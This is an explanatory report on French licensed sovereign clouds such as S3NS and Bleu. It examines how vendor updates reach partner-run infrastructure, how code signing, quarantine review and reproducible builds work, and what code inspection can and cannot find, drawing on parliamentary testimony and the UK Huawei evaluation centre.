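# Vendor software updates and control planes in partner-run sovereign clouds: who can reach hosted data and AI model weights

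## What a licensed sovereign cloud is and what the US vendor still supplies

A cloud provider rents out machines that it looks after, and its customers use them to run programs and store data. In a licensed sovereign cloud, two companies share the provider's job. A foreign technology company, the licensor, writes the software. A local company, the operator, uses it under licence to run its own cloud, separate from the licensor's worldwide public cloud. A ministry, hospital or bank can then, in principle, use Google's or Microsoft's technology without handing its data to either company. The industry uses "sovereign" loosely for a cloud under local law and local management.

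A government rule created much of the demand in France. In 2021 the government adopted its "Cloud au centre" (cloud at the centre) doctrine, and French public bodies must keep sensitive data on clouds that meet SecNumCloud, a security standard set by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. US companies cannot qualify. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, head of public affairs at Google Cloud in France, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that the doctrine had convinced Google it could no longer compete for such data in its own name. His testimony is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the transcript of the inquiry's hearing with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google instead licensed its technology to a French company that could qualify.

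### How the two companies divide the work

The operator owns or rents the data centres, employs the administrators, and handles customer contracts, support and billing. The licensor supplies the cloud software and continues to provide new services, improvements and security fixes for as long as the arrangement lasts. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told the same inquiry that updates arrive every day, because a cloud provider maintains a large catalogue of operating systems, databases and other programs that customers can start in a few clicks, and every item needs upkeep (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

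A licensor may also supply hardware designs. Philippe Limantour, technology and cybersecurity director of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft publishes the specifications of all its servers through the Open Compute Project, an industry scheme for sharing such designs. An outsider cannot learn from these specifications which machines a particular operator has bought or who wrote the low-level software inside them.

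A licensed cloud is commercially attractive because it closely copies the vendor's own. Geraud de Lescazes described customers who divide their work between Google's public cloud and its French partner's according to how sensitive the data are, with the same architecture, software and administration console on both. The operator also benefits from research and development that costs Google billions, without paying for it. But a closer copy makes the operator more dependent on the vendor, because more of its cloud consists of code that its own engineers did not write.

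### S3NS and Bleu

S3NS is the brand name of Thales Cloud Sécurisé, a French company that the defence and electronics group Thales set up in 2022 in partnership with Google. Its cloud, PREMI3NS, contains Google components, including Compute Engine for virtual machines (simulated computers that can share a physical machine) and the BigQuery data warehouse. Only S3NS employees run it, in data centres in France, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. About thirty customers tried it before it was generally available as a qualified cloud. The energy company EDF has selected it for strategic data, and Thales uses it for internal systems and engineering.

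ANSSI qualified the service for three years on 17 December 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) covers infrastructure such as virtual machines and storage, platforms such as managed databases, and containers, which are packaged programs that run the same way on any suitable machine. It does not cover finished applications such as email and office software. Google's artificial intelligence services were not yet available on S3NS in May 2026, but Geraud de Lescazes expected them before the end of the year.

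Bleu is owned by Orange, the telecoms group, and Capgemini, the IT services company, which first announced it in May 2021. Microsoft is its licensor but holds no shares in it. Orange says Bleu covers Azure cloud services and Microsoft 365, the office and email suite. When Bleu began commercial activities, it was aiming to obtain the qualification in 2025, according to Mobile Europe's *Capgemini and Orange’s trusted cloud j-v Bleu begins commercial operations*. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* later gave the first half of 2026. Bleu still did not have the qualification at the hearing on 13 May 2026.

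Customers had begun migrating to Bleu's version of Microsoft 365 by October 2026, before Bleu had qualified. Clapaud's *Le cloud Bleu est là* (2026) reported that Bleu became generally available that month with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. The qualification was still in progress on 19 October, with the end of 2026 as the new target, according to FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu* (2026), a sponsored article from a migration company that works with Bleu. No announcement that Bleu had qualified appears to have followed by early December.

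Because of this difference in status, claims about S3NS can rest on a regulator's decision, while claims about Bleu rest mainly on statements by the companies involved. Limantour told the inquiry that he did not have the details of how Bleu had implemented its system. His remark fits Microsoft's account of itself as a licensor at arm's length, but it also means that Microsoft can give only limited evidence about what happens inside Bleu's cloud.

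Germany has similar offerings based on both Microsoft and Google technology. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, offers Microsoft technology to German public bodies. Google markets its partner-run model as Google Cloud Dedicated.

### What SecNumCloud requires

The current version of the standard, 3.2, dates from 8 March 2022. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets rules for most of what a provider does, including vetting staff, controlling access, managing encryption, guarding buildings, installing software, handling incidents and dealing with suppliers. Version 3.2 mainly added criteria on protection from non-European law. Strubel counted 1,200 checks in all, some technical and some about nationality, capital and governance. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* describes how an evaluation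 centre uses a grid that lists the minimum checks for each requirement. ANSSI makes the final decision.

*Offre Google Cloud-Thales* (Latombe, 2022), a written question to the government from the member of parliament who later chaired the 2026 inquiry, raised the possibility that Google might control S3NS in practice, even if not formally. The government replied in June 2023 by setting out the ownership limits. No single company based outside the European Union may hold more than 24% of the operator's capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%. Nor may they have a veto or the right to appoint a majority of the operator's board, whether by contract or under its statutes.

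S3NS is well within these limits. Google owns 5% and has one observer's seat, with no vote or veto. Geraud de Lescazes compared S3NS to a house that Google partly owns but may not enter, and whose doorbell it may not even ring. Thales examines each new version of Google's software in a quarantine environment, and it alone decides whether to put that version into service. De Lescazes was speaking for a company that has an interest in describing S3NS this way, but Strubel, who has no stake in the sale, separately confirmed that French teams have the source code and can inspect each update.

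Latombe had also asked whether Thales could really audit Google's code, and what would protect customers against backdoors (hidden ways into a system). The government gave only a general assurance that the standard includes technical criteria. The caps don't address these questions because they cover only who owns the operator and who votes on its board. A licensor's influence over the machines comes from writing the code, so Microsoft can have influence at Bleu, which runs on its software, without owning any of the company.

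SecNumCloud has rules for that relationship. It allows foreign technology if a European operator has mastered it. ANSSI requires the operator to keep a full list of the third parties that contribute to the service, including developers, and to tell customers which of them can access data. The operator's contracts must require these third parties to keep security at least equal to its own and to let a qualification body audit them. The extent of the evaluators' checks on Google is not public. The decision on S3NS refers to the evaluation reports but does not give their findings.

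Strubel objects to calling S3NS a "hybrid" offer because it implies that the other qualified clouds are purely European. He told the Assemblée nationale that all of them depend to some degree on foreign operating systems, databases or virtualisation software, and that no company has full mastery of every component in a cloud. He has a point, and many of the risks in S3NS and Bleu exist elsewhere in milder form. But each licensed cloud concentrates its dependence on one company, which writes the core software and continues to change it.

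### What the licensor's code does inside

Some of the US vendor's code provides the services customers see. A more sensitive part is the control plane, the software that creates, configures, authorises and moves whatever customers run. Suppose a hospital requests a virtual machine with a large disk. The control plane checks that the requester is authorised, picks a physical server, creates the disk and connects the two. Someone who took over the control plane could use the same powers to delete that disk or attach a copy of it to a different machine.

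Firmware is the low-level software inside processors, network cards, accelerators and the small management controllers that can restart a server remotely. It runs beneath the operating system, so programs running above it can't easily detect when it does something it shouldn't. Chip and server manufacturers write much of it, so the operator also has to trust code from these additional suppliers.

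In code signing, the licensor uses a secret cryptographic key to compute a signature for the finished program before releasing it. The receiving machine checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the program was signed with the licensor's key and has not been changed since. It does not show that the program is harmless, because the key holder can also sign a flawed or malicious version.

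Besides ordinary data, the hosted material that matters most here is model weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training produces and that make up an AI model. They are stored as files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the company that paid to train it, and the original stays in place, so nothing is visibly missing. A customer may bring its own weights to S3NS or Bleu. The licensor may also place weights there. If the AI services due on S3NS include Google's own models running locally, Google will also have reason to ask who can read the operator's disks.

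### Who could reach what

Both the licensor and the operator could misuse a channel into the cloud. Misuse by the licensor could be a company decision, an employee acting alone, or the company carrying out an order from its government. The operator's administrators work with the machines every day, and Strubel was blunt that the SecNumCloud standard gives no guarantee against them. It requires the operator to protect data from third parties, but customers still have to trust the operator, which is why the operator must be European.

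The third actor is an outside attacker, such as a criminal group or an intelligence service, who has no legitimate role in the system but can exploit the access of someone who does. ANSSI finds that the attacks it handles increasingly come through suppliers, including maintenance firms, IT contractors and cloud providers, and that attackers also increasingly target software components. An attacker who broke into a licensor's build system could try to send the operator malicious code carrying the licensor's signature.

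Anything they might do falls into three categories: reading, altering and stopping. Reading means seeing or copying what a customer has stored, such as a patient file or a set of model weights. Altering means changing what is stored, or the software and permissions around it. For example, someone who tampered with a model's weights might make it give wrong answers on one subject and normal answers on everything else. Stopping means making what is stored unavailable by shutting down machines, deleting files or destroying the keys that decrypt them.

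A defence against one kind of access may do little against another. Encryption can keep a thief from reading a stolen file, for example, but it does not stop someone with access to the disk from erasing it. One kind of access can also lead to another, since an intruder who can change permissions can give himself permission to read the data.

The first protection a licensed cloud offers is separation from the US vendor. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified to the Assemblée nationale that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud and that Microsoft has no operational control over them. If so, an engineer at Microsoft's headquarters cannot simply log in to a Bleu server, and Microsoft cannot switch one off remotely as it could in its own data centres. Strubel says the same of qualified clouds generally. Technology suppliers have no access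 to the data and no part in daily operation, so they cannot interrupt the service directly, though a long halt in updates is a separate danger. This separation removes the easiest ways for a vendor to reach the data or stop the service.

They do not remove the licensor's code, which runs inside the boundary with whatever access it needs to do its job. The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, ordinarily has access to their memory, and storage software handles every file. Both can do this without a connection to the licensor. A hidden instruction could be set to run on a certain date or when the software handles a particular kind of file, and an honest mistake could also do damage. Strubel recalled the faulty update to a leading security product that paralysed millions of computers worldwide just before the 2024 Paris Olympics.

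Disconnection protects model weights better against theft than against corruption or crashes. Malicious code that reads the weights must still send them out before a distant thief can use them, but code that corrupts the weights or crashes the machine running them needs no outbound connection. ANSSI therefore requires the operator to be able to inspect and block both incoming software and outgoing operational data, on equipment that the operator runs in a zone isolated from the rest of the infrastructure.

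## How a vendor's update reaches the partner's machines

After a licensed cloud opens, the licensor's new code enters it through an update pipeline, which runs from the licensor's build system to the operator's production machines. S3NS is the best-documented case because Thales and Google have both publicly described parts of its pipeline.

Suppose a Google engineer fixes a bug in the program that reads customers' files from disk. That program handles every file, including any model weights customers have stored, so even a small change to it is very sensitive.

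### From an edit to a signed release

In a security paper last updated in May 2024, Google Cloud describes how a change moves through Google's own infrastructure. An engineer submits the change to a central code repository, where a second engineer has to approve it. A trusted build system then turns the source code into a binary, a program a computer can run. The system also produces and signs a manifest, a record of how it built the binary.

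The next check happens just before the program starts. Google runs its software on a system called Borg, which launches several billion containers a week. A control called Binary Authorization for Borg validates the signature on the manifest and blocks programs that skipped the required review and build. One engineer therefore can't put code written on a laptop straight into production, but two working together might, as might anyone authorized to change the check's rules.

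This description covers Google's own data centres, and Google Cloud says that not every part of its infrastructure uses every control. S3NS runs a separate copy of the same platform, so its software probably starts in the same pipeline. The paper does not cover how Google prepares releases for partners.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the signing system first computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents. It then uses its secret key to make a signature that is valid only for that hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so someone who intercepts the storage fix on its way to France can't add code to it without invalidating the signature.

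But a signature doesn't show that the code is harmless or how the file came to be signed. If an attacker altered the code inside the build system, the signature would still be genuine, and anyone who stole the signing key could make signatures that look the same as Google's.

Provenance records fill part of this gap by linking a binary to the source code and build system that produced it, so an investigator can later examine what went into it. Most software buyers don't get these records. Strubel complained to the Assemblée nationale that we know more about a sausage, which we can trace back to the pig, than about the software we buy. He expects some improvement from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials listing a product's components.

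If Google sent S3NS a build manifest with each update, S3NS could check that the binary was built from the source code its engineers can read. Neither Thales nor Google mentions sharing these manifests when describing the service.

### Interception and quarantine at S3NS

Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, explains in Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* that S3NS intercepts each Google update and sends it to a quarantine environment before it reaches the machines customers use. The quarantine environment is a separate copy of the cloud that holds no customer data. On its product page for Google Cloud Dedicated, the platform underneath S3NS, Google Cloud calls the crossing point the Boundary Proxy. The partner must review and approve everything that passes through it in either direction.

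In quarantine, S3NS uses automated tools to take each binary apart and work out what it does (reverse engineering), and checks it against a series of security criteria. It then watches how the new version behaves compared with the previous one. S3NS decides whether the update may go into the customers' environment only after these tests.

Comparing versions is a sensible way to examine our storage fix. The new program should read files slightly differently. If it also opens a network connection that the old one never opened, S3NS has good reason to block the update. Reviewers don't need to understand the whole program each time, as long as they can explain the difference. But this method assumes the previous version is sound, so it would never reveal a hidden function that was there from the first installation.

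In its account, Thales does not list the security criteria or say how many updates S3NS has rejected. It does say that about five million system components change each year on average.

That comes to roughly 13,700 a day, or almost 70 for each of S3NS's nearly 200 employees. If they work 220 days a year, each would have to deal with about 114 per working day, or one every four minutes. This assumes that all employees, including sales and support staff, do nothing else.

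People can't read all of this code, so software must do nearly all of the checking, and people review what it flags. How much they review depends on how sensitive the tools are. If the tools flagged one component in a thousand, a small team would get about 14 a day and could study each of them properly. At one in a hundred, the team would get 137 a day and have to skim. These rates are only illustrations, since Thales does not publish the real rate.

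The five million figure is hard to interpret because Thales does not define a component. It may count a shared library once for every program that contains it. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud provider Scaleway, told the parliamentary inquiry that his company makes 72 updates a day (quoted in Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*). The S3NS figure is about 190 times as large. S3NS has a bigger catalogue than many rivals, but a gap that wide suggests the two companies are counting different things. If the five million components came from a few hundred distinct changes a day, people could review a fair share of those changes. The figure is good evidence that S3NS depends on automation, but it doesn't show how much human review also takes place.

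### Who decides what the machines will run

Approving updates in quarantine does little if production machines can also run software that nobody approved. The operator can let only approved updates cross the boundary. This works against a licensor on the outside, but not against an attacker who has taken over an administrator's workstation and copies a program straight onto a production server.

The operator can countersign an update, which means adding its own signature after testing, and set each server to check for that signature and reject any update without it. Someone who stole Google's signing key would then also need the operator's key to install an update.

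According to Google Cloud's product page, the partner has exclusive control over "all cryptographic roots of trust", the keys and chips on which later checks depend. The notice for Google Cloud's conference session *The S3NS universe* makes the same claim about S3NS specifically. If these roots include the keys that production servers use to check software, then S3NS can block any update, because the servers would reject one signed only by Google. But the phrase might cover only the keys behind user identities and customer encryption, and the servers could still check updates against a Google key. Neither company says which key an S3NS server uses to check a program before starting it. A prospective customer should ask, because the answer determines whether S3NS's approval is a technical barrier or a procedure that its staff follow.

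Google Cloud also states on the product page that local operators "build all components directly from source", which is hard to reconcile with Vuillard's description of taking apart binaries that Google has released. Taking apart binaries would be a roundabout way to study a program that S3NS had built itself. Google's sentence appears under the heading "Security-Critical Systems", so S3NS may build only those systems, such as the ones that handle identity and authentication, and receive the rest ready-made. Or it may both build components and receive Google's binaries, then compare the two.

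Where the software is built matters most if someone attacks Google's build system. Malicious code planted there would end up in Google's binaries, but not in a program that S3NS built on its own machines from clean source code. If the operator builds only some components, it has to find any malicious code in the others by inspection. Building locally does not protect against malicious code in the source itself.

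An operator that holds the keys can approve its own builds, including one it has altered, and Google's second reviewer could not stop it. A customer with valuable weights on S3NS therefore relies less on Google and more on Thales. SecNumCloud permits this because the standard is not meant to protect customers from the operator.

### Stolen keys and old versions

The Update Framework is an open specification for distributing software updates safely. Its designers assumed that someone would eventually steal a signing key, so they divided the signing among several keys. Root keys determine which other keys are valid. Targets keys sign the list of approved files and their hashes. A snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, and a timestamp key signs a short-lived note that identifies the newest snapshot.

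In the usual arrangement, an attacker needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together to make machines install a malicious file. The owner can make this harder by requiring several signatures for a decision, for example from any three of five root keyholders, and by keeping the most powerful keys on devices that never connect to a network. If a lesser key is lost or stolen, the root keyholders can revoke and replace it.

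The framework also protects against rollback attacks. Suppose version 8 of our storage program had a serious security flaw, which Google fixed in version 9. An attacker who can interfere with updates could offer the machines version 8 again. Its signature remains genuine, so a system that checks only signatures will accept it. Under The Update Framework, each signed list carries a version number and an expiry date. Machines record the highest version number they have received and reject any list with a lower one. If an attacker blocks new updates, the machines can detect this when their latest list expires. Google Cloud has a related protection for the low-level software on its own servers, checking that each machine is running the intended version as well as checking signatures.

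A licensed cloud could use the requirement for several signatures to split authority between the licensor and the operator, with one key for each. Thales and Google don't mention The Update Framework in their descriptions of S3NS, though Google may well have its own equivalent. Such a system would protect S3NS from a thief with one of Google's keys, but it would protect S3NS from Google itself only if S3NS held a key whose signature the machines also required.

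### Rollout and rollback

Once S3NS has approved the storage fix, it still has to replace a program that customers are using. In Google's own data centres, Borg starts the new version next to the old one, and a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, gradually moves traffic across. For deeper changes, Google can move a customer's running virtual machine to another server. These methods limit the damage from an honest mistake, because only some requests reach the new version at first, and the operator can send them back to the old version while it is still there. S3NS manages its own deployment, but Thales does not describe the stages.

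Going back to an earlier version is harder, because a machine that refuses old software will block a legitimate return to version 8 just as it would block a rollback attack. The usual solution is to republish the old program under a new version number with fresh signatures. If only Google held the keys needed to produce those signatures, S3NS would need Google's help to undo a Google update.

Rollback also repairs only some kinds of harm. It can restore a service that crashed, but corrupted files need a clean backup, and removing a malicious version won't recover model weights it has already sent to an outsider. For weights, checks before installation therefore matter more than the ability to roll back.

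### Bleu and Delos

Much less information is available about the clouds that use Microsoft's technology. Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*, a white paper for customers considering a move to Bleu, focuses on who runs the service. Bleu's own teams work around the clock from two centres, one in the Paris region and one near Rennes. They maintain the hardware, operate the services, watch for attacks and support customers. Bleu aims to offer all of Azure and Microsoft 365 with the same service levels as Microsoft. This implies a steady flow of updates from Microsoft and some pressure to install them quickly.

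Customers can't tell from any of this whether Bleu takes binaries apart, adds its own signature or only tests that the new version works. Microsoft still writes the software, so its assurance that it has no operational control over Bleu doesn't settle the question either.

Corine de Bilbao of Microsoft France told the Assemblée nationale that the company gives ANSSI secure, read-only access to a selection of its source code. Strubel said that French teams at S3NS have the source code and analyse updates systematically. De Bilbao's statement is weaker evidence about Bleu than Strubel's is about S3NS, because the access she described belongs to the agency and covers only some of the code.

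SecNumCloud should narrow the gap, because Bleu can qualify only if it shows that it can inspect and block incoming software. S3NS went through the same evaluation, but the standard's wording allows operators to inspect in different ways and at different depths.

A French decision would not settle the question for Delos in Germany, even though Bleu and Delos both use Microsoft's technology. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that Germany's cybersecurity authority had not chosen a certification as demanding as SecNumCloud. Delos may check updates as carefully as S3NS does, or more so, but it would have to show what happens in its own pipeline, because that can't be inferred from S3NS's procedure or Bleu's plans.

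### The cost of waiting

While an update is in quarantine, the customers' machines run the old version, and any security hole the update would close stays open. Strubel testified that the number of software vulnerabilities published each year has grown by an average of 18% a year over the past five years, to about 50,000. He added that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication, too fast for most organisations to respond.

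Taken literally, that second figure means that attackers start using more than 16,000 new vulnerabilities a year on the day they become public. It seems more likely to mean a third of the much smaller group that attackers are known to exploit. Strubel did not give a source for it. His point about speed holds either way, because for some vulnerabilities a delay of one day is already too long.

Even instant approval would not fully protect S3NS against these fastest attacks, since they begin on or before the day the vulnerability becomes public. The delay from inspection does more harm when attackers take a few days or weeks to exploit a vulnerability. The patch itself can help them, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the supplier fixed, much as S3NS does in quarantine. This is easiest with open-source components, whose code anyone can download,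 and harder with Google's internal programs, because attackers normally can't get the binaries.

Delay also creates a backlog because there are so many updates. If each component spent one day in quarantine, about 13,700 would be waiting at any moment. If each spent a week, about 96,000 would be waiting, and many of them would depend on one another. S3NS would then be testing updates against a production system that was already several versions behind. Vuillard does not give the average time in quarantine or say whether urgent security fixes go through a faster process.

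The analyst Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* how long new services take to reach S3NS's customers. Google first delivers a service to S3NS's infrastructure, and customers can use it only after staff training, a security assessment and qualification by ANSSI. This used to take about six months, and S3NS now expects about one month under a more agile process agreed with ANSSI. During the hearing with Strubel, Chatelain worried that serious holes could appear if a cloud needed daily updates but took six months to qualify. However, qualifying a new service and updating an existing one are separate processes. A month's wait for a fix to a database that a bank already uses could be dangerous, while the same wait for a new database product would not make the bank any less safe.

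Other defences can give the operator more time. Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France told the inquiry that a vulnerability in the code is not necessarily exploitable, because an attack may need ten, fifteen or twenty small steps and blocking one of them can be enough. An operator might close off a network route to the vulnerable program while it examines the patch. Strubel also said that layered defences reduce the problem, but he added that software makers still have to tackle it when they design their programs. He said most organisations already can't keep up with the flow of patches, and he expects the pressure to grow as AI gets better at finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.

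One compromise is for the partner to run fewer tests on urgent security fixes and examine ordinary updates at length. This would shorten the most dangerous delays, but an attacker inside the licensor's pipeline could label a malicious update as urgent to avoid the full tests. It would be safer to install an urgent fix quickly on a few machines and keep analysing it while they run, although customers on those machines would bear the risk for everyone else.

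Strubel pointed out that Google's updates at S3NS are checked far more closely than the Microsoft updates that French ministries and companies install almost automatically on their own computers. Those computers get patches sooner, along with anything else in the updates.

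## What inspection of code and binaries can find

French engineers at S3NS can read Google's source code and analyse every update, but they can't find every vulnerability that way. Strubel acknowledged this under oath to the Assemblée nationale, saying that if examining code revealed every flaw, cybersecurity would already be a solved problem. What inspectors can find depends on the kind of flaw and on whether they examine the source code, the binary or both.

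### Reading code and taking binaries apart

Source code is the easiest form of a program to read because it keeps the names the programmers chose and the comments they wrote. In the storage program from the last section, a reviewer can find the function that decides who may open a file and trace every path that leads to it. Automated tools can search for known bad patterns, such as copying data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Source review is good at finding missing checks and crude backdoors such as a fixed password. It often misses flaws that arise only when several programs, each correct on its own, work together.

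A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the comments and many of the names. Reverse engineering recovers some of the program's structure from those instructions. It is slow, but it examines what the machine will run, which may differ from what a reader of the source expects.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* says inspectors at the British centre found unsafe copying functions behind safe-looking names in the software of a mobile base station. The code called functions with "safe" in their names, which were supposed to check that copied data would fit. Lines elsewhere made the compiler replace some of these with ordinary functions that make no such check, so someone who read only the calls would have approved them. In the binary for a part that handles outside traffic, about 11% of the direct calls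 to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions.

Comparing each version with the last, as S3NS does, saves work only if the vendor makes small changes. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that Huawei's patches were so large that the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four British phone companies. S3NS has a single platform to follow, so comparison should work better there. But a new compiler can change the instructions in thousands of programs at once, even if their source code hasn't changed, and an attacker could hide a malicious change in such an update.

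Behavioural testing, which means running the program and watching what it does, can catch crashes, unexpected network connections and access to files the program has no reason to open. However, a backdoor can stay inactive until it receives a secret number. A 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a tester trying a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Reverse engineering might reveal the comparison with the secret number, though a careful attacker would make it look like part of a normal check. Testing would also miss code that reacts only to real customer files, because the quarantine environment contains no customer data.

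### Checking that a binary matches its source

Suppose the storage program's source code contains one rule, which gives a file only to users with permission to read it. During compilation, an intruder in the vendor's build system adds a second rule that also gives the file to anyone who sends the number 7316. The vendor signs the result without noticing. The operator's reviewers correctly approve the source code, because the backdoor exists only in the compiled program on the server.

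Reviewers could catch this by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the vendor's binary. But two builds often differ even when nobody has tampered with either, because the compiler may write the date or a folder name into the binary or arrange its parts in a different order. If 40,000 bytes of a 50-million-byte program differ for harmless reasons and the intruder's rule takes up another 30, the reviewers would have to explain nearly all the differences to be sure of finding those 30 bytes. With a reproducible build, the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same bytes, so any difference is a reason to stop the update.

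Source access without this check is therefore weak evidence about what a server runs. *Building Blocks for a Safer Open Source Supply Chain* (Zacchiroli, 2024) explains why attackers target build systems. Third parties often compile code that others wrote, and an attacker who breaks into their systems can compromise the binaries in ways that a source code audit would not detect. The SolarWinds attackers used this method.

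Google already checks other people's software this way. Its OSS Rebuild project recompiles open-source packages and compares the results with the published versions. *23rd July 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the comparison first removes harmless differences, such as those caused by file compression. Google then publishes the build instructions and the outcome. The list of results Willison retrieved had 9,513 lines, including duplicates. According to Google's *Open Source Security*, users can repeat a build themselves, and a package's security no longer has to depend on its publisher's build system. Outsiders can't do the same for Google's private cloud code, but S3NS could if it has the complete source code and build tools.

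Whether S3NS does this is not public. Cyrielle Chatelain, the parliamentary inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel whether the aim was to be able to rebuild the software from its code. He described source access and systematic analysis but did not answer the question about rebuilding. Thales describes opening binaries and comparing them with earlier versions. In the statement discussed in the last section, Google Cloud says local operators build from source but doesn't mention checking the results against Google's binaries. If S3NS installs binaries from Google and has never matched them to the source code, the code it reviews may differ from the code its servers run.

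### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Even a perfect match proves less than it seems to, because the inspector also has to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers normally compile each new version with the previous one.

Thompson's attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the binary. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could see this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. From then on, the clean source code produces a tampered compiler, which produces a tampered login program.

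If a tampered compiler adds a secret password to the login program, an inspector who rebuilds the program with that compiler will get exactly the vendor's binary, including the password. Reproducible builds can't reveal the attack if everyone uses the same tampered compiler.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler, T, of independent origin. The inspector uses T to compile the source code of the suspect compiler, A, which gives a new compiler, X. The bytes of X differ from those of A because T generates instructions differently, but X should behave as A's source code prescribes. The inspector then compiles the same source code with X and gets Y.

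If A has not been tampered with, it also came from compiling that source code with a compiler that behaves as the code prescribes, so Y and A should be identical, byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, Y and A should differ, because T would not have inserted those changes. The method works only if A's builds are reproducible and T does not contain the same hidden changes. T can be slow and have unrelated bugs, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly.

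S3NS would need to run this test only once for each compiler release, and compilers change less often than the programs they build. But the test does not show whether A's source code is harmless, and tampered hardware or another tampered build tool could interfere with the result.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The UK has run the longest test of this kind of vetting. The Huawei centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the staff needed the clearance that Britain requires for frequent access to classified information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products the centre examined. The NCSC's head chaired an oversight board set up in 2014, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

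Outside auditors checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* concluded that the safeguards had worked well in 2020, despite lapses such as the late delivery of six of nine hardware requests.

The centre was small, with 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 two years later. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. The inspectors relied on tools that scanned all of the equipment's software, because it was too large and complex for people to inspect unaided.

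At the end of 2018, British officials still couldn't confirm that the Huawei source code inspected in Banbury was the code running in the country's networks, as they had always intended to do. Some of Huawei's build tools gave varying results, and its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. Huawei produced a repeatable build of one broadband product, but British operators couldn't install it because it depended on other versions that their networks lacked.

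By the end of 2019 the centre had verified a match for eight builds, but each still took special effort, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. The 2021 report again gives a figure of eight and records Huawei's commitment to provide matching builds for all officially released network products sold to British operators from December 2020.

The centre also found a lot of bad code. One version of the base station software held 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, but that release appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines. Huawei's fix introduced another major problem, and the NCSC told the company to rewrite the code.

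From 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, a phrase ITPro's *UK gov* quoted from that year's report. Even that assurance depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of the defects. The NCSC blamed the flaws on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

In 2020 new US trade restrictions on Huawei threatened the inspectors' ability to assess some products, and the NCSC advised operators to stop buying those products. Little is public about the years since. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the government stopped publishing the board's reports after 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government later replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

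The centre's work is strong evidence that a small, skilled team can find many ordinary flaws. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the centre reported no deliberate ones, which could mean that there were none or that they were well hidden. Google's build system appears far more orderly than Huawei's was, so S3NS should find it easier than the centre did to match binaries to source code, if it tries.

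### TikTok and Microsoft

When the Chinese company ByteDance owned TikTok, the app's security plan for the United States gave the American software company Oracle the job of reviewing TikTok's source code and compiling the app. This would have solved the problem of matching the binary to the reviewed source code, because Oracle would have produced the binary that users received. The amount of code was harder to deal with. The US Justice Department argued in court in 2024 that there were about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years.

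At 220 working days a year, the review would have had to cover about three million lines a day, so almost all of it would have had to be automated. Much of the code would also have changed before the review was finished. The US government decided that the plan did not protect it enough from ByteDance.

Microsoft has run a source-access scheme for governments since 2003. ANSSI has read-only access to a selection of Microsoft's code, which lets it investigate a particular concern or search that code for bugs. Unless ANSSI can also compile the code, it can't show that Microsoft's binaries were built from it.

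### When a bug is deliberate

In 2003 someone slipped two lines into a copy of the source code of Linux, the open-source operating system. One contained "uid = 0" where a reader would expect "uid == 0". The missing equals sign meant the code would make the user the administrator instead of checking whether they already were. Linux developers noticed the change because it had no matching record in the main copy of the code.

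Anyone could read the source, but only a comparison of records exposed the change. If a trusted developer had submitted the same lines in the normal way, reviewers might not have noticed the missing character. If they had found it later, the developer could have called it a typing error, since programmers often make the same mistake innocently.

An inspector can therefore rarely prove from the code that a flaw was deliberate, but can block an update without that proof. The NCSC pointed out that many different attackers could exploit Huawei's accidental flaws. Intent matters more for deciding what to do next. A vendor that planted a flaw knows about it before the inspector does, and if the inspector finds it, the vendor can apologise and send a fix without revealing that it was deliberate.

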